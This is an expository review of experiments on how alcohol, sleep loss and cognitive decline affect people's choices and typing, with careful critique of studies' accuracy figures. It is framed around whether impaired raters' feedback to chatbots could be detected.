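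Corazzini and colleagues used a placebo to separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of believing oneself drunk. They found that alcohol did not make people more willing to take risks, and it may have made women slightly more cautious. It made people more impatient and reduced their donations to humanitarian causes. But only 39 people took part in the alcohol and placebo sessions, and earlier randomised experiments had variously found that alcohol increased patience, had no effect on it, or made people more impulsive only at the higher of two doses.

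Consistency tests can miss some changes, such as increased impatience. A person who always takes $20 today over $25 next month is impatient but does not contradict herself. If she makes that choice only when drunk and regrets it every morning, her evening choices conflict with her morning preferences, but a test of only her evening choices won't detect the conflict.

A similar experiment produced the opposite result on generosity. In *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making*, Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 82 people at the University of Arkansas to drink either tonic water with vodka, aiming for a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, or tonic water with only a trace of vodka. The participants then made 59 decisions. Those with higher alcohol levels were more generous and cooperative. The researchers found no effect on maths and logic problems, risk-taking, overconfidence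 or the choice of a snack. People with higher alcohol levels did better at a task that tests whether an irrelevant number distorts an estimate, a result the researchers call odd.

With seven types of task and one test for each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30% if alcohol has no effect, so the odd result may be due to chance. The disagreement about generosity is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to correct feedback for drunkenness. A developer cannot subtract the effect of alcohol from a person's answers without knowing its direction, and these experiments disagree about the direction even for a simple decision about giving money away.

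### Choosing at the wrong time of day

Sleepiness is a clearer example of an impairment that changes people's choices but leaves them consistent. In *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014) used a questionnaire to identify students who were naturally most alert in the morning or in the evening. They randomly assigned each student to a session at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m., without offering the other time. Of the 202 who took part, a little over half came at the time of day when they were naturally more alert. The others reported being sleepier and having slept less than they needed.

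Each student made 50 decisions about dividing tokens between two accounts. At the end, the computer chose one decision and one account at random and paid the student only for the tokens in that account. Putting everything in one account was a gamble, while an equal split guaranteed the same payment either way. The exchange rate between the accounts changed with each decision, so the researchers could test the choices against GARP. With only two accounts, every violation includes a direct contradiction between two choices, so this design cannot reveal a longer cycle without one.

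The sleepier students satisfied GARP as often as the others, but they took more risk. Castillo and colleagues argue that the difference must be a change in preference, because extra noise would have produced more violations. Random assignment makes it likely that the time of day caused the change. (About 84% of the students with a suitable time turned up, and 79% of those with an unsuitable one, so selective attendance is not an obvious explanation.)

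The evidence that sleepier students take more risk is weaker than the evidence that they choose as consistently as other students. The journal version of *Sleepiness, choice consistency, and risk preferences* repeats the comparison using only students with an efficiency index close to 1. The sleepier students still took more risk, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Castillo and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the smaller sample, but noise is least likely to explain a difference among these students. An analysis that also allowed for gender gave a p-value of 0.062 when the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

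Response times would have been little help in identifying the sleepier students, whose median was 8 seconds, compared with 7 for the others. They were slower when the two accounts offered nearly equal terms, which could mean that sleepiness makes close decisions harder or that the students had no preference between the accounts. The sleepiness was mild, and nobody had stayed up all night.

Dickinson and Drummond (2008), in *The effects of total sleep deprivation on bayesian updating*, had the same people judge probabilities when rested and after losing a night's sleep. Participants' final choices were just as accurate in both states, but after sleep loss they gave significantly less weight to new information. A sleep-deprived person might rate a chatbot's correction of an earlier mistake differently than when rested, without contradicting themselves.

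### Ability and shopping

Consistency may be more useful for detecting lasting impairment than for detecting drunkenness or sleepiness. Chen and colleagues found that consistency in their experiments was related to cognitive ability but also depended on practice and on whether people followed simple rules. For example, someone who always splits the tokens equally will satisfy GARP without thinking about the prices. A person with declining abilities could therefore score well by following such a rule.

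They mainly wanted to know whether people who choose consistently in an experiment also do so in ordinary life. They obtained records from a chain of more than 400 supermarkets in southern China and selected 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. Of these, 1,055 agreed to make 22 decisions about dividing money between two accounts, much like those in the sleepiness experiment. The researchers could then calculate each person's consistency separately from the experiment and from the shopping records.

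The two scores were uncorrelated on all four indices the researchers used. In a second experiment, 302 customers divided money between risky accounts, divided money between themselves and others, and chose food. Scores on those three tasks were moderately correlated, so something about a person seems to affect their scores across similar tasks, but it does not carry over to their choices in the supermarket.

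The lack of correlation may arise because shopping data are a poor measure of consistency. Tastes change over two years, and Chen and colleagues found that consistency in the supermarket varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. A household that buys more vegetables in summer may violate GARP without anyone making a mistake. If so, the lack of correlation doesn't show that a person reasons well in one setting and badly in another, but a developer still couldn't use a short test with gambles to decide whose everyday choices to trust.

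Comparing people with their own baseline might not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues also compared how consistently 938 customers chose in different periods between 2018 and 2021. The correlations between periods were generally low, though they were higher under stronger assumptions about people's preferences. If a healthy person's score varies that much between periods, a drop in it is weak evidence of impairment.

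### Consistent choices that change between states

The coffee and beer purchases violate GARP only if the same preference ranking must account for both. If the person bought the extra beer on a Friday night and the extra coffee the next morning, each purchase can be consistent with their preferences at the time. The index of 0.8 then reflects how much their tastes changed overnight, and is no reason to think either purchase was a mistake.

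Researchers can distinguish a shift in preferences from confusion by checking the consistency of the same person's sober choices, drunk choices and both sets combined. If each set is consistent on its own but the combined set is not, the person's preferences have shifted. If the drunk choices are inconsistent on their own, alcohol may have made them noisier. Castillo and colleagues could not run this test because each student took part at only one time of day. They instead inferred a shift from the difference in averages between different groups of people.

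*A model of decision making under alcohol intoxication* (McMullin, McCarthy and Davis-Stober, 2021) combines two effects of alcohol. The first parameter makes a person's perception of the options noisier. The second changes how much attention each feature gets, to reflect the theory that alcohol narrows attention to whatever is most prominent.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two. Suppose a reply to an angry email scores 4 for immediate satisfaction and 1 for its consequences, while a calmer reply scores 2 and 4. A sober person who weights the two features equally gives the angry reply 2.5 and the calm one 3. If alcohol only adds noise, this person will choose the calm reply less reliably but still more than half the time. If alcohol instead raises the weight on satisfaction to 80%, the scores become 3.4 and 2.4, and the person will choose the angry reply.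 The person would rank any number of replies by the same formula, so the drunken choices would be transitive.

A filter that removed inconsistent raters would therefore remove drunk raters whose choices were noisy but keep those whose priorities had changed. It would miss the more serious problem for a reward model, because a shift that many raters share does more damage than random errors.

Detecting that a person's choices shift when they are drunk would not show which choices were mistaken. If a person reversed all their pairwise preferences when drunk, their drunk ranking would be as transitive as their sober one. Measuring consistency more precisely does not remove this difficulty, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes.

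Some tasks have a clear standard for what counts as a mistake. In the sleepiness experiment, each account had the same chance of paying out, so it was a mistake to put more tokens in the account where they cost more. Swapping the two amounts would have offered the same possible payments at the same odds, with some of the budget left over. Castillo and colleagues found that the sleepier students made no more of these mistakes. A factual question put to a chatbot can have a similarly clear standard, but the choice between an angry reply and a calm one usually does not. A developer who counts only the sober answer has to justify doing so on other grounds, such as the person's own wish to be judged by it.

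## Sleep-loss experiments: reaction lapses and typing

Response times barely distinguished the sleepier students in the gambling experiment from the others. Sleep researchers can detect sleepiness much more clearly with tasks that require no decisions. In their usual test, the psychomotor vigilance test, people only press a button when a signal appears.

### How the vigilance test works

*Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss* (Basner and Dinges, 2011) describes the standard version of the test. A person watches a red box on a screen for ten minutes. After a random wait of 2 to 10 seconds, a counter appears in the box and starts counting milliseconds. The person presses a button as quickly as possible, which stops the counter and displays the response time for a second. This repeats about nine times a minute, with a new random wait each time.

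A response that takes 500 milliseconds or longer counts as a lapse, and pressing the button before the signal or within 100 milliseconds of it counts as a false start. If 30 seconds pass without a response, the computer plays a sound and records a lapse. The test is long and dull because even very sleepy people can perform normally for a short time if they make an effort. People hardly improve with practice, so researchers can repeat the test every two hours without the learning effects that complicated the phone experiments with alcohol.

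Basner and Dinges gave the test to 43 adults who spent only four hours in bed on each of five nights, and to 31 who stayed awake for 33 hours.

| Sleep loss | Extra lapses per test | Chance of being slower than when rested |
|---|---|---|
| One night of 4 hours | 1.2 | 72% |
| Two nights | 2.4 | 79% |
| Three nights | 3.5 | 79% |
| Four nights | 5.6 | 83% |
| Five nights | 7.8 | 89% |
| Awake for 15 to 33 hours | 11.1 | 97% |

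The last column follows from the published effect sizes if changes in speed are normally distributed. It compares averages of several tests, so a single test would do worse.

Basner and Dinges do not report sensitivity or specificity, and the percentages in the table cannot be used in their place. A company that flagged everyone who responded more slowly than their own rested average would catch 72% of people after one short night. It would also flag about half of all rested people, because a rested person is slower than their own average about half the time.

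The measured effect of sleep loss depends heavily on the statistic used. If a person responds in 250 milliseconds three times and then nods off for 5 seconds, that one lapse raises the average response time to about 1,440 milliseconds, nearly six times the usual figure. Basner and Dinges recommend converting each time to a speed (responses per second) before averaging. In this example, the average speed falls from 4 to about 3. In the 33-hour experiment, the effect size was 1.93 for average speed but only 0.64 for average response time, which was distorted by two people with extremely long lapses. A chatbot company that logged average reply times would have a worse version of this problem, because its users also step away from the conversation.

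A ten-minute test is too long for many workplaces, so Basner, Mollicone and Dinges (2011), in *Validity and Sensitivity of a Brief Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT-B)*, tried a three-minute version on a handheld device, with waits of 1 to 4 seconds. People responded faster and lapsed less on it, so the researchers lowered the threshold for a lapse to 355 milliseconds. Effect sizes were on average 23% smaller than on the long test. A later comparison, *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity*, found the short version inadequate. The need for a new threshold shows that 500 milliseconds is a convention for one test, and a company could not apply it to taps in a chat window.

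### Large and stable differences between people

People vary widely around the average increase of 11 lapses. In *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features*, Chua, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) analysed tests from 160 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 who had stayed awake all night in a laboratory. Individual averages ranged from 0 to 13.6 lapses per test in the least affected quarter and from 30.6 to 52.8 in the most affected quarter.

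These differences persist when people are tested again. In *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures*, participants went without sleep on two occasions, and about 79% of the variation in lapses came from stable differences between people. *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss* extends the finding to gaps of months and years. So even if a company knew exactly how long someone had been awake, that would be a poor guide to how impaired they were.

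Chua and colleagues also tried to predict people's vulnerability to sleep loss from a single test taken while they were rested. Their model put about 70% of people in the correct group (resilient, intermediate or vulnerable), compared with 37% by chance. For the vulnerable group, sensitivity was about 70% and specificity 89%. The study defined a quarter of the participants as vulnerable, so roughly a third of the people the model labelled vulnerable were not. The true accuracy is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers searched more than a hundred candidate measures for the combination that scored best in cross-validation.

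### Hours awake as an alcohol level

The best-known comparison of sleep loss with alcohol is *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997). Dawson and Reid tested 40 people on a computer task that required hand–eye coordination, once while keeping them awake through the night and once while gradually giving them alcohol. Average performance fell about as far after 17 hours awake as it did at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, and about as far after 24 hours as at 0.10%.

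The equivalence is based on the average score of one group on one tracking task. Alcohol harms some abilities much more than others, and there is no reason to expect sleep loss to harm them in the same proportions, so a different task could give a different alcohol level for the same 17 hours. The equivalence also doesn't apply to individuals, because people differ widely after a sleepless night. Seventeen hours after a normal waking time is around midnight or later, so part of the decline may come from the body clock.

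A matching score also doesn't identify the cause. In *Reliability and validity of a 3-min psychomotor vigilance task*, Benderoth, Hörmann and colleagues (2021) tested the same 47 people after sleep loss and after alcohol, and both slowed their responses significantly. This could suit a company that only wants to know whether someone is impaired. But sleep loss and alcohol may change a person's preferences in different ways, so a company that wanted to correct for the change would need to know which one caused it.

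### Grogginess and key presses

The vigilance test interrupts whatever a person is doing, but software can record typing in the background. In *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard*, Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2015) looked for signs of impairment in hold time, which is how long a key stays pressed, usually around a tenth of a second. They expected hold time to depend less on the text and typing skill than the time between keystrokes does.

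Fourteen healthy people aged 20 to 39 typed out a Wikipedia article of their choice for 15 minutes on their own computers during the day, when they felt rested. That night they texted the experimenters before going to sleep. The experimenters phoned 70 to 80 minutes later, when the participants were probably in deep sleep, and had them type for another 15 minutes. Being woken this way causes sleep inertia, a grogginess that typically lasts 15 to 30 minutes. Everyone repeated both sessions at least a week later.

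Giancardo and colleagues divided each session into short periods and plotted the distribution of hold times in each. They reduced the session to two numbers: the most common hold time, averaged over the periods, and a measure of how much the distributions varied between periods. Groggy people tended to hold keys longer and less steadily. A classifier compared each session with an earlier one by the same person and estimated whether the person had gone from rested to groggy. Its AUC was 0.93 in the first round and 0.91 in the second. The median hold time alone gave AUCs of at most 0.76 and 0.79.

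The second-round figure is more trustworthy because the researchers chose their method's settings to separate rested from groggy typing as much as possible in the first round. But it comes from the same 14 people, and with so few, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.8 to nearly 1.

Another weakness is that every pair of sessions counted as a change combined a daytime session with a night-time one, while every pair counted as no change came from the same part of the day. The classifier could therefore have detected anything that differs between typing by day and by night, such as dim light or sitting up in bed with a laptop. A third session, typed late in the evening before sleep, would have helped to separate these explanations.

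### A network that first learned to recognise typists

Most people type for far less than fifteen minutes at a time. Acien, Morales and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Mental Fatigue in the General Population*, used the same 14-person dataset to test whether 150 keystrokes, less than a minute of typing, would be enough to detect fatigue.

A neural network normally needs thousands of labelled examples, and nobody had typing data from thousands of people known to be tired at the time. Acien and colleagues therefore started with TypeNet, a network they had already trained to tell about 100,000 people apart by their typing. For each keystroke, TypeNet receives four durations but not which key was pressed: the hold time, the time from one press to the next (their definition of flight time), the time from a release to the next press, and the time from one release to the next. It turns the sequence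 into 128 numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. Training had placed sequences by the same person much closer together than sequences by different people.

The researchers left TypeNet unchanged and added one layer of artificial neurons, which they trained to rearrange these positions by state instead of by person. They used triplets of typing samples from a single participant: an anchor (A), a second sample in the same state (P) and a third in the other state (N). In its usual form, the penalty that training tries to reduce is:

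penalty = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α)

Here d is the distance between two samples and α is a margin. The penalty is zero when the anchor is at least α farther from the sample in the other state than from the sample in the same state. Because all three samples come from one person, the layer cannot reduce the penalty just by learning who types slowly.

To test the system, Acien and colleagues left out each person in turn and measured the distance between pairs of that person's samples. The system treated a large distance as a sign that the person's state had changed. The AUC was 0.72, with a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 73%. If one comparison in ten involved a real change, only about 22% of the system's alarms would be correct. An alarm also doesn't show whether the person has become tired or recovered, since the distance is the same in both directions.

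A random forest, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.68 on the same 150 keystrokes and 0.78 on five minutes of typing. The extra typing therefore helped more than TypeNet's training on data from 100,000 people.

This is also the most likely reason the AUCs are so much lower than those of Giancardo and colleagues, who had about 20 times as many keystrokes per sample. Hold times vary a lot from one key press to the next, and a short sample averages out less of that variation. It is also too short to show whether typing stays steady over several minutes, which was half of the earlier method. The earlier figures may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers designed their two measures and chose the settings using these participants. Since both papers use the same recordings, the second does not independently confirm the first.

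### Accumulating evidence over several sessions

The upper figure of 0.80 comes from a simulation of continuous monitoring. Acien and colleagues followed 15 rested typing samples from a person with 15 groggy ones. After each sample, the system took the probability of the sample's score if the person was groggy, divided it by the probability if the person was rested, and added the logarithm of the result to a running total. The total stayed near zero while the typing looked rested and rose when it began to look groggy. The system raised an alarm when the total crossed a threshold. At the threshold where false alarms and missed changes were equally common, both rates were 20%, and detection took three or four samples.

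The researchers subtracted this 20% from 100% and called the result an AUC of 80%, but it is the sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. A detector with those rates would usually have a higher AUC, about 0.88 if the scores in both states are normally distributed with the same spread. But the simulation also favoured the system by estimating its probabilities from other rested and groggy samples by the same person. Each new user would therefore have to supply labelled examples of their own groggy typing.

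Acien and colleagues then applied their model to typing recorded from 251 healthy volunteers during their normal computer use. Average scores were lower in the morning and around midday, and higher in the afternoon and overnight, much as studies of alertness would predict. This pattern is encouraging, but it can't show that the model recognises when a particular person is tired, because nobody recorded how tired the volunteers were. The score measured how much each session differed from the previous one, less than two hours earlier, so high afternoon scores might instead mean that people were switching between more varied tasks.

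### What counts as being tired

Other researchers have reported both much better and much worse results. According to Acien and colleagues, Ulinskas and colleagues had 53 people type a fixed password and detected increasing fatigue between consecutive sessions with up to 91% accuracy. Van Slooten and colleagues found that adding typing measures to sleep-related markers did not improve the detection of mental fatigue.

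Having everyone type the same password removes a large source of variation, but people are likely to type it faster with practice. Ulinskas and colleagues labelled fatigue by time of day, using morning, afternoon and evening sessions to stand for different levels. Unless they corrected for practice, a classifier could tell later sessions from earlier ones without detecting fatigue. The labels would also be wrong throughout for anyone who works best in the evening.

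Van Slooten and colleagues used questionnaires to decide who was fatigued, and they listed the subjectivity of the answers as a limitation. An unreliable questionnaire makes every marker look worse than it is. In the experiment with two sleepless nights, 58% of the variation in self-rated sleepiness came from stable differences between people, compared with 79% for lapses. If typing had a correlation of 0.5 with people's real fatigue, and 58% of the variation in a questionnaire reflected real fatigue, typing would correlate with the questionnaire at only 0.5 × √0.58, or 0.38. The sleep-related markers may also already contain the information that typing provides, in which case adding typing would not help.

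Feeling tired and performing badly are different things, so better questionnaires would not solve the whole problem. In *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, people who did badly on one performance test tended to do badly on others, and different self-ratings agreed with one another, but the self-ratings did not agree with the test results. Block, Bove and Nourbakhsh (2022), in *The Role of Remote Monitoring in Evaluating Fatigue in Multiple Sclerosis*, separate fatigue, a felt lack of energy, from fatigability, a measurable decline in performance. They cite a study in which typing distinguished people with multiple sclerosis from healthy people and was related to their level of disability, but not to their scores on a standard fatigue questionnaire. Many fatigue questionnaires cover the previous one to four weeks, but the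 answers mostly reflect the worst and most recent days.

A company could avoid the memory problem by asking users how tired they feel when they rate an answer, but some users would be performing better or worse than their reported tiredness would suggest. Training the detector to predict lapses instead would give the company an objective target, but lapses measure attention to a dull task rather than judgment. Dickinson and Drummond's experiment showed that people can still choose accurately after a sleepless night.

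### Whether sleep inertia can stand in for tiredness

Both sets of typing results from the 14-person dataset depend on sleep inertia. Giancardo and colleagues chose it because it is easy to produce in healthy people and wears off quickly. They note that its effect on performance is comparable to that of 24 hours without sleep. As with the alcohol equivalence, a similar drop in performance does not mean the same abilities have declined.

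Sleep inertia, the grogginess just after waking, may affect typing differently from many hours awake. Brain imaging cited by Giancardo and colleagues suggests that, after waking, the regions that control movement become active later than the brainstem and the front of the brain. Hold time depends on finger movement, so it may be unusually sensitive to this state. Someone who has been awake since seven in the morning has no such delay, and their main problem may be occasional lapses of attention, which would appear as long pauses between keys. When Basner and Dinges measured the effects of short nights, they left out the 8 a.m. test because their participants had just woken up and inertia could have distorted the results.

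Acien and colleagues nevertheless call their system a detector of mental fatigue. A person who is still rating chatbot answers at 2 a.m. has probably not been to bed. To test whether the system would work for that person, researchers would need to record the same people typing after a rested morning, after a long day awake and after a sudden waking, then check whether a model trained on the sudden-waking recordings recognises fatigue after a long day awake.

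## Clinical comparisons: typing and cognitive decline

Most studies of typing and cognitive decline use a case-control design. Researchers compare people who already have a diagnosis (the cases), usually of mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease, with healthy volunteers (the controls). Experimenters can get volunteers drunk or keep them awake, then test the same people again after they recover, but they can't do this with cognitive decline because it usually takes years and may never reverse.

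### How the design flatters a detector

A case-control study is a quick way to find out whether a marker is worth pursuing, but its accuracy figures tend to be higher than the marker would achieve in everyday use. One reason is that researchers recruit people who clearly have the condition and people who clearly don't, which leaves out many of the hardest people to classify.

Suppose typing speed has a correlation of 0.5 with cognitive ability, and both are normally distributed. If researchers compare people at least 1.5 standard deviations below average in ability with people above average, typing speed will have an AUC of about 0.86. If a company uses it to separate everyone at least one standard deviation below average from everyone else, the AUC will be about 0.76. Typing speed is equally informative in both cases, but the company also has to classify the people who fall between the researchers'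 two groups.

Patients also make up a much larger share of the study sample, often close to half, than of the public, so a flag is much more likely to be correct in the study than among a company's users.

The groups may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the disease. Patients from a memory clinic may be older than the volunteers, have less schooling, or have a spouse who writes most of their messages. Researchers try to match the groups, but they can only do so on traits they have recorded.

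### A nearly perfect result

*Discriminant Power of Smartphone-Derived Keystroke Dynamics for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Park, 2024) reported one of the best results for any marker of impairment. The study compared 64 healthy people with 47 who had mild cognitive impairment, recruited from senior centres and daycare centres in South Korea. Both groups averaged about 75 years of age, a little over six years of schooling and more than 11 years of typing experience, so these factors are unlikely to explain the result. The patients had poor memories for their age and education, but lived independently and scored normally on a general cognitive test.

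For a month, a keyboard app recorded when participants pressed and released keys on their own phones. Park analysed 2,740 typing sessions, leaving out those with 40 key presses or fewer, and measured flight time, the interval between releasing one key and pressing the next. All participants took the Korean version of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a standard screening test scored out of 30.

| Measure | Healthy average | Patient average | AUC |
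|---|---|---|---|
| Hold time | 109 ms | 185 ms | 0.976 |
| Flight time | 623 ms | 1,352 ms | 0.997 |
| Screening test | 25.8 points | 22.8 points | 0.831 |

With a threshold of 884 milliseconds, flight time had a sensitivity of 97.9% and a specificity of 96.9%, so it missed one patient and wrongly flagged two healthy people.

Park reports a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 53.2% for the screening test, but these two figures seem to be swapped. Sixty of the 64 healthy people is 93.8%, but no whole number of the 47 patients gives that percentage. The test therefore appears to have missed nearly half of the patients and wrongly flagged only about 6% of healthy people. Typing still did better, mainly by finding more patients.

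Park chose the threshold that worked best for these 111 people and did not test it on anyone else. That usually inflates accuracy, though probably not by much here, because the groups barely overlapped. The patients took more than twice as long between keys, yet they did as well as the healthy group on a test of finger dexterity. Park suggests that poor working memory slowed them down. They did score lower on a working-memory test, but the averages and spreads imply an AUC of only about 0.82 for that test. Such a modest difference in working memory seems unlikely to separate the groups' typing almost completely.

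Slower typists also had lower screening scores, with a correlation of about 0.5. The difference between the groups would produce a correlation of roughly that size even if typing speed had no relation to ability within either group. The study therefore gives little reason to think that typing speed could measure how impaired someone is. The methods section lists typing sessions from 35 patients, but the results cover 47, and the difference is unexplained.

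A year later, Park (2025) corrected the description of the app in *Correction*. The original article named it as Neurokeys, a product of the company Neurocast, but participants had used an app that Park developed independently. Park attributes the mistake to ChatGPT, which was supposed only to polish the English, and states that the results are unaffected. The abstract of the corrected article still names Neurokeys. The change matters mostly to anyone who wants to repeat the study, because they would need Park's own app and evidence that it records times accurately. The correction does not address the number of patients.

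### More modest results elsewhere

Other studies have found much smaller differences. Ntracha, Iakovakis and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment Through Natural Language and Touchscreen Typing Processing*, recorded six months of everyday typing by 11 people with mild cognitive impairment and 12 controls, all from a Greek day centre. They also asked participants for up to four short written texts, such as a message to a friend or a happy memory, and measured features such as vocabulary range and the ratio of nouns to verbs.

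Typing had an AUC of 0.78, writing 0.76 and the two combined 0.75. Combining them did not improve the result, but only 15 people, five of them controls, had supplied both kinds of data. With so few participants, none of these figures is precise. For typing alone, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

The controls in this study had complained of memory problems that doctors attributed to normal ageing. This makes the comparison harder and more realistic than one with volunteers who have no complaints, because people worried about their memory are the most likely to seek a test. However, half of the patients had minimal to mild depression, while none of the controls did. Depression can also slow typing, so it may explain part of the difference.

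In *A novel framework to estimate cognitive impairment via finger interaction*, Holmes, Tripathi and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how well people think from their typing, instead of sorting them into two groups. During a clinic visit, 77 people copied a passage and described a picture on a laptop, then copied another passage and answered questions on a phone. The estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment.

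The correlations were about 0.5 for memory and 0.42 for executive function. Executive function includes reasoning and planning, and is probably the closest of these abilities to judging a chatbot's answer. Typing had no reliable positive relationship with attention. Some people in both groups had Parkinson's disease, which directly affects movement. Holmes and colleagues tested their models on people left out of training, but had no separate group of participants. Several of the researchers, including Holmes, worked for nQ Medical, whose software recorded the typing.

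Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, pooled the results of earlier studies. For mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's disease, they found an AUC of 0.84, a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.82. These figures are a better guide than Park's, but they are less solid than they look:

- All the studies used a case-control design.
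- The studies disagreed so much about specificity that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.94.
- When a study reported several models, Alfalahi and colleagues treated them as independent, which makes the pooled figures look more certain than they are.
- Of the 254 patients in the six studies they identified, 170 came from one study in which people tapped a pressure sensor and did not type at all.

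A detector with this pooled accuracy would be correct in about 78% of its flags in a sample with Park's mix of patients and healthy people. That share would fall to about 54% among people over 65, 20% of whom have mild cognitive impairment according to Ntracha and colleagues, and to about 9% among a chatbot's users if 2% of them had the condition.

Accuracy is also lower outside the clinic. Across all the conditions they reviewed, most often Parkinson's disease, Alfalahi and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.89 for typing recorded in clinics and 0.82 for typing recorded elsewhere. At home, people type in irregular bursts, and mood and time of day affect their typing. Alfalahi and colleagues therefore urge caution about moving from supervised tests to everyday monitoring. Park's AUC of 0.997 is even more surprising because the data came from everyday phone use.

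### Detecting age instead of decline

Healthy people also type more slowly as they get older. Moon, Huh and colleagues (*Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability*, 2025) recorded phone typing from 177 healthy Korean adults for an average of 25 weeks. Their best standard model predicted the age of people left out of training with an average error of 3.7 years. It did almost as well using only measures of speed and ignoring how often people typed.

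The error may be somewhat larger in practice, because the researchers tuned their models using the same cross-validation that they used to estimate it. Nobody in the study was over 58, and 125 participants were under 30, so it cannot show how precisely a model can estimate the age of people in their seventies from typing. But it does show that a model can learn a good deal about age from typing even when no disease is present.

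If the patients in a study are older than the healthy volunteers, a detector of decline could look much better than it is. Suppose the volunteers are 65 on average and the patients 75, with a standard deviation of 6 years in each group, and a model can estimate age from typing with a typical error of 6 years. A model that only estimated age would then have an AUC of about 0.80, close to the pooled figure for mild cognitive impairment, without detecting any impairment.

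Matching the groups by age prevents this within a study. Park, Ntracha and colleagues, and Holmes and colleagues all had groups of similar age, but when Holmes and colleagues adjusted for age, their estimate of the relationship between typing and language ability still changed by 29%.

Matching doesn't make a threshold suitable for people of other ages. In the study by Moon and colleagues, younger adults took about 200 milliseconds from one key press to the next. That interval includes the hold time, so their flight times were shorter. A typical 25-year-old could therefore take four times as long and remain well below Park's threshold of 884 milliseconds. A threshold low enough to detect that change would flag most of Park's healthy 75-year-olds, and a company that used it to discount feedback would reduce the influence of older people in general.

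### Larger studies and the lack of follow-up

In the Intuition study, the largest relevant project, the drug company Biogen, Apple and several universities monitored about 23,000 American adults through their iPhones and Apple Watches. The app recorded typing speed in the background, along with sleep, movement and other phone use. Participants also took cognitive tests and filled in questionnaires about their memory and thinking. According to Alzforum's *Mobile Devices Track Brain Health in 23,000 People* (2025), the study ended shortly before its planned completion because Biogen withdrew funding.

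The first results provide little evidence about typing. In *Smartwatch- and smartphone-based remote assessment of brain health* (2025), Butler, Yang and colleagues identified mild cognitive impairment from demographic information, a 30-minute cognitive test and the questionnaires. Alzforum reports an accuracy of 85% for the combination, 79% for the questionnaires alone and 66% for the test alone. Jason Hassenstab, a researcher commenting on the study, pointed out that this comparison is partly circular. Some participants had entered the impaired group by reporting their own diagnosis, so it isn't surprising that their own reports predicted it.

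*Digital detection of MCI* (Butler, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 556 people diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) with more than 16,000 other older adults. A brief phone test had an AUC of 0.72, about the same as a 30-minute test. Repeating the tests raised the AUC to 0.80. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 72% each at a balanced threshold. Because so few people in the sample had MCI, only about 8% of those flagged at that threshold would have the diagnosis.

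These tests were designed to measure thinking, and participants knew they were taking them. It would be surprising if ordinary typing did far better, as it did in Park's study. The Intuition data could help settle whether it does, but in March 2025 Butler still described linking the background measurements to cognition as a next step, and the 2026 analysis again relied on interactive tests. David Berron, another researcher quoted by Alzforum, said the field had yet to show convincingly that passive monitoring can reliably detect cognitive changes.

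The most useful study would record the typing of people who are still healthy and wait several years to see who declines. It would include borderline cases and a realistic share of patients, and recruit everyone the same way regardless of diagnosis. No such study seems to have shown yet that typing predicts later decline. Ntracha and colleagues followed their participants for six months, but nobody's condition progressed. In *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker*, Nguyen, Leow and Ajilore (2023) found only ten eligible studies of phone typing and cognition, and these covered multiple sclerosis and mood disorders as well as dementia.

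### No recent healthy baseline

Personal baselines helped detect drunkenness and grogginess because researchers could first record each person in a normal state. With lasting decline, a company may have no data from before the decline began. Someone who opens an account at 74, after three years of decline, will have an impaired baseline from the first day.

A detector that compares long-standing users with their own recent typing can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a person's flight time rises steadily from 600 to 900 milliseconds over five years, or 5 milliseconds a month. Each month will differ from the average of the previous three by only 10 milliseconds. The standard deviation among Park's healthy participants was 135 milliseconds, and one person's typing could easily vary by more than 10 milliseconds from month to month. Comparing the person with a record from five years earlier would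 show the whole change, but ageing, a new phone or arthritis could also explain it.

Fluctuations in performance might indicate cognitive decline without an old baseline for comparison. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that early in cognitive decline, people's performance varies more from one occasion to the next. A company could measure this from a few weeks of typing. But drinking, poor sleep and a changeable routine also make performance vary more, so fluctuation alone wouldn't distinguish someone in decline from a parent with a new baby.

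Asking people about their own abilities is another way to compare them with their past. Butler suggests that this is one reason the questionnaires outperformed the cognitive test. Someone with an average score may have scored much higher when younger and be well aware of the change. But not everyone notices their own decline, and people who expect to lose influence over a product if they report memory problems have a reason not to report them.

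### What a diagnosis shows about a preference

A diagnosis describes a person over months or years, but a company would have to decide how much to trust a single rating. A discount based on the diagnosis would be the same for every task, even though the impaired memory of Park's patients matters much more for judging whether a chatbot has contradicted something from an hour earlier than for comparing two short answers.

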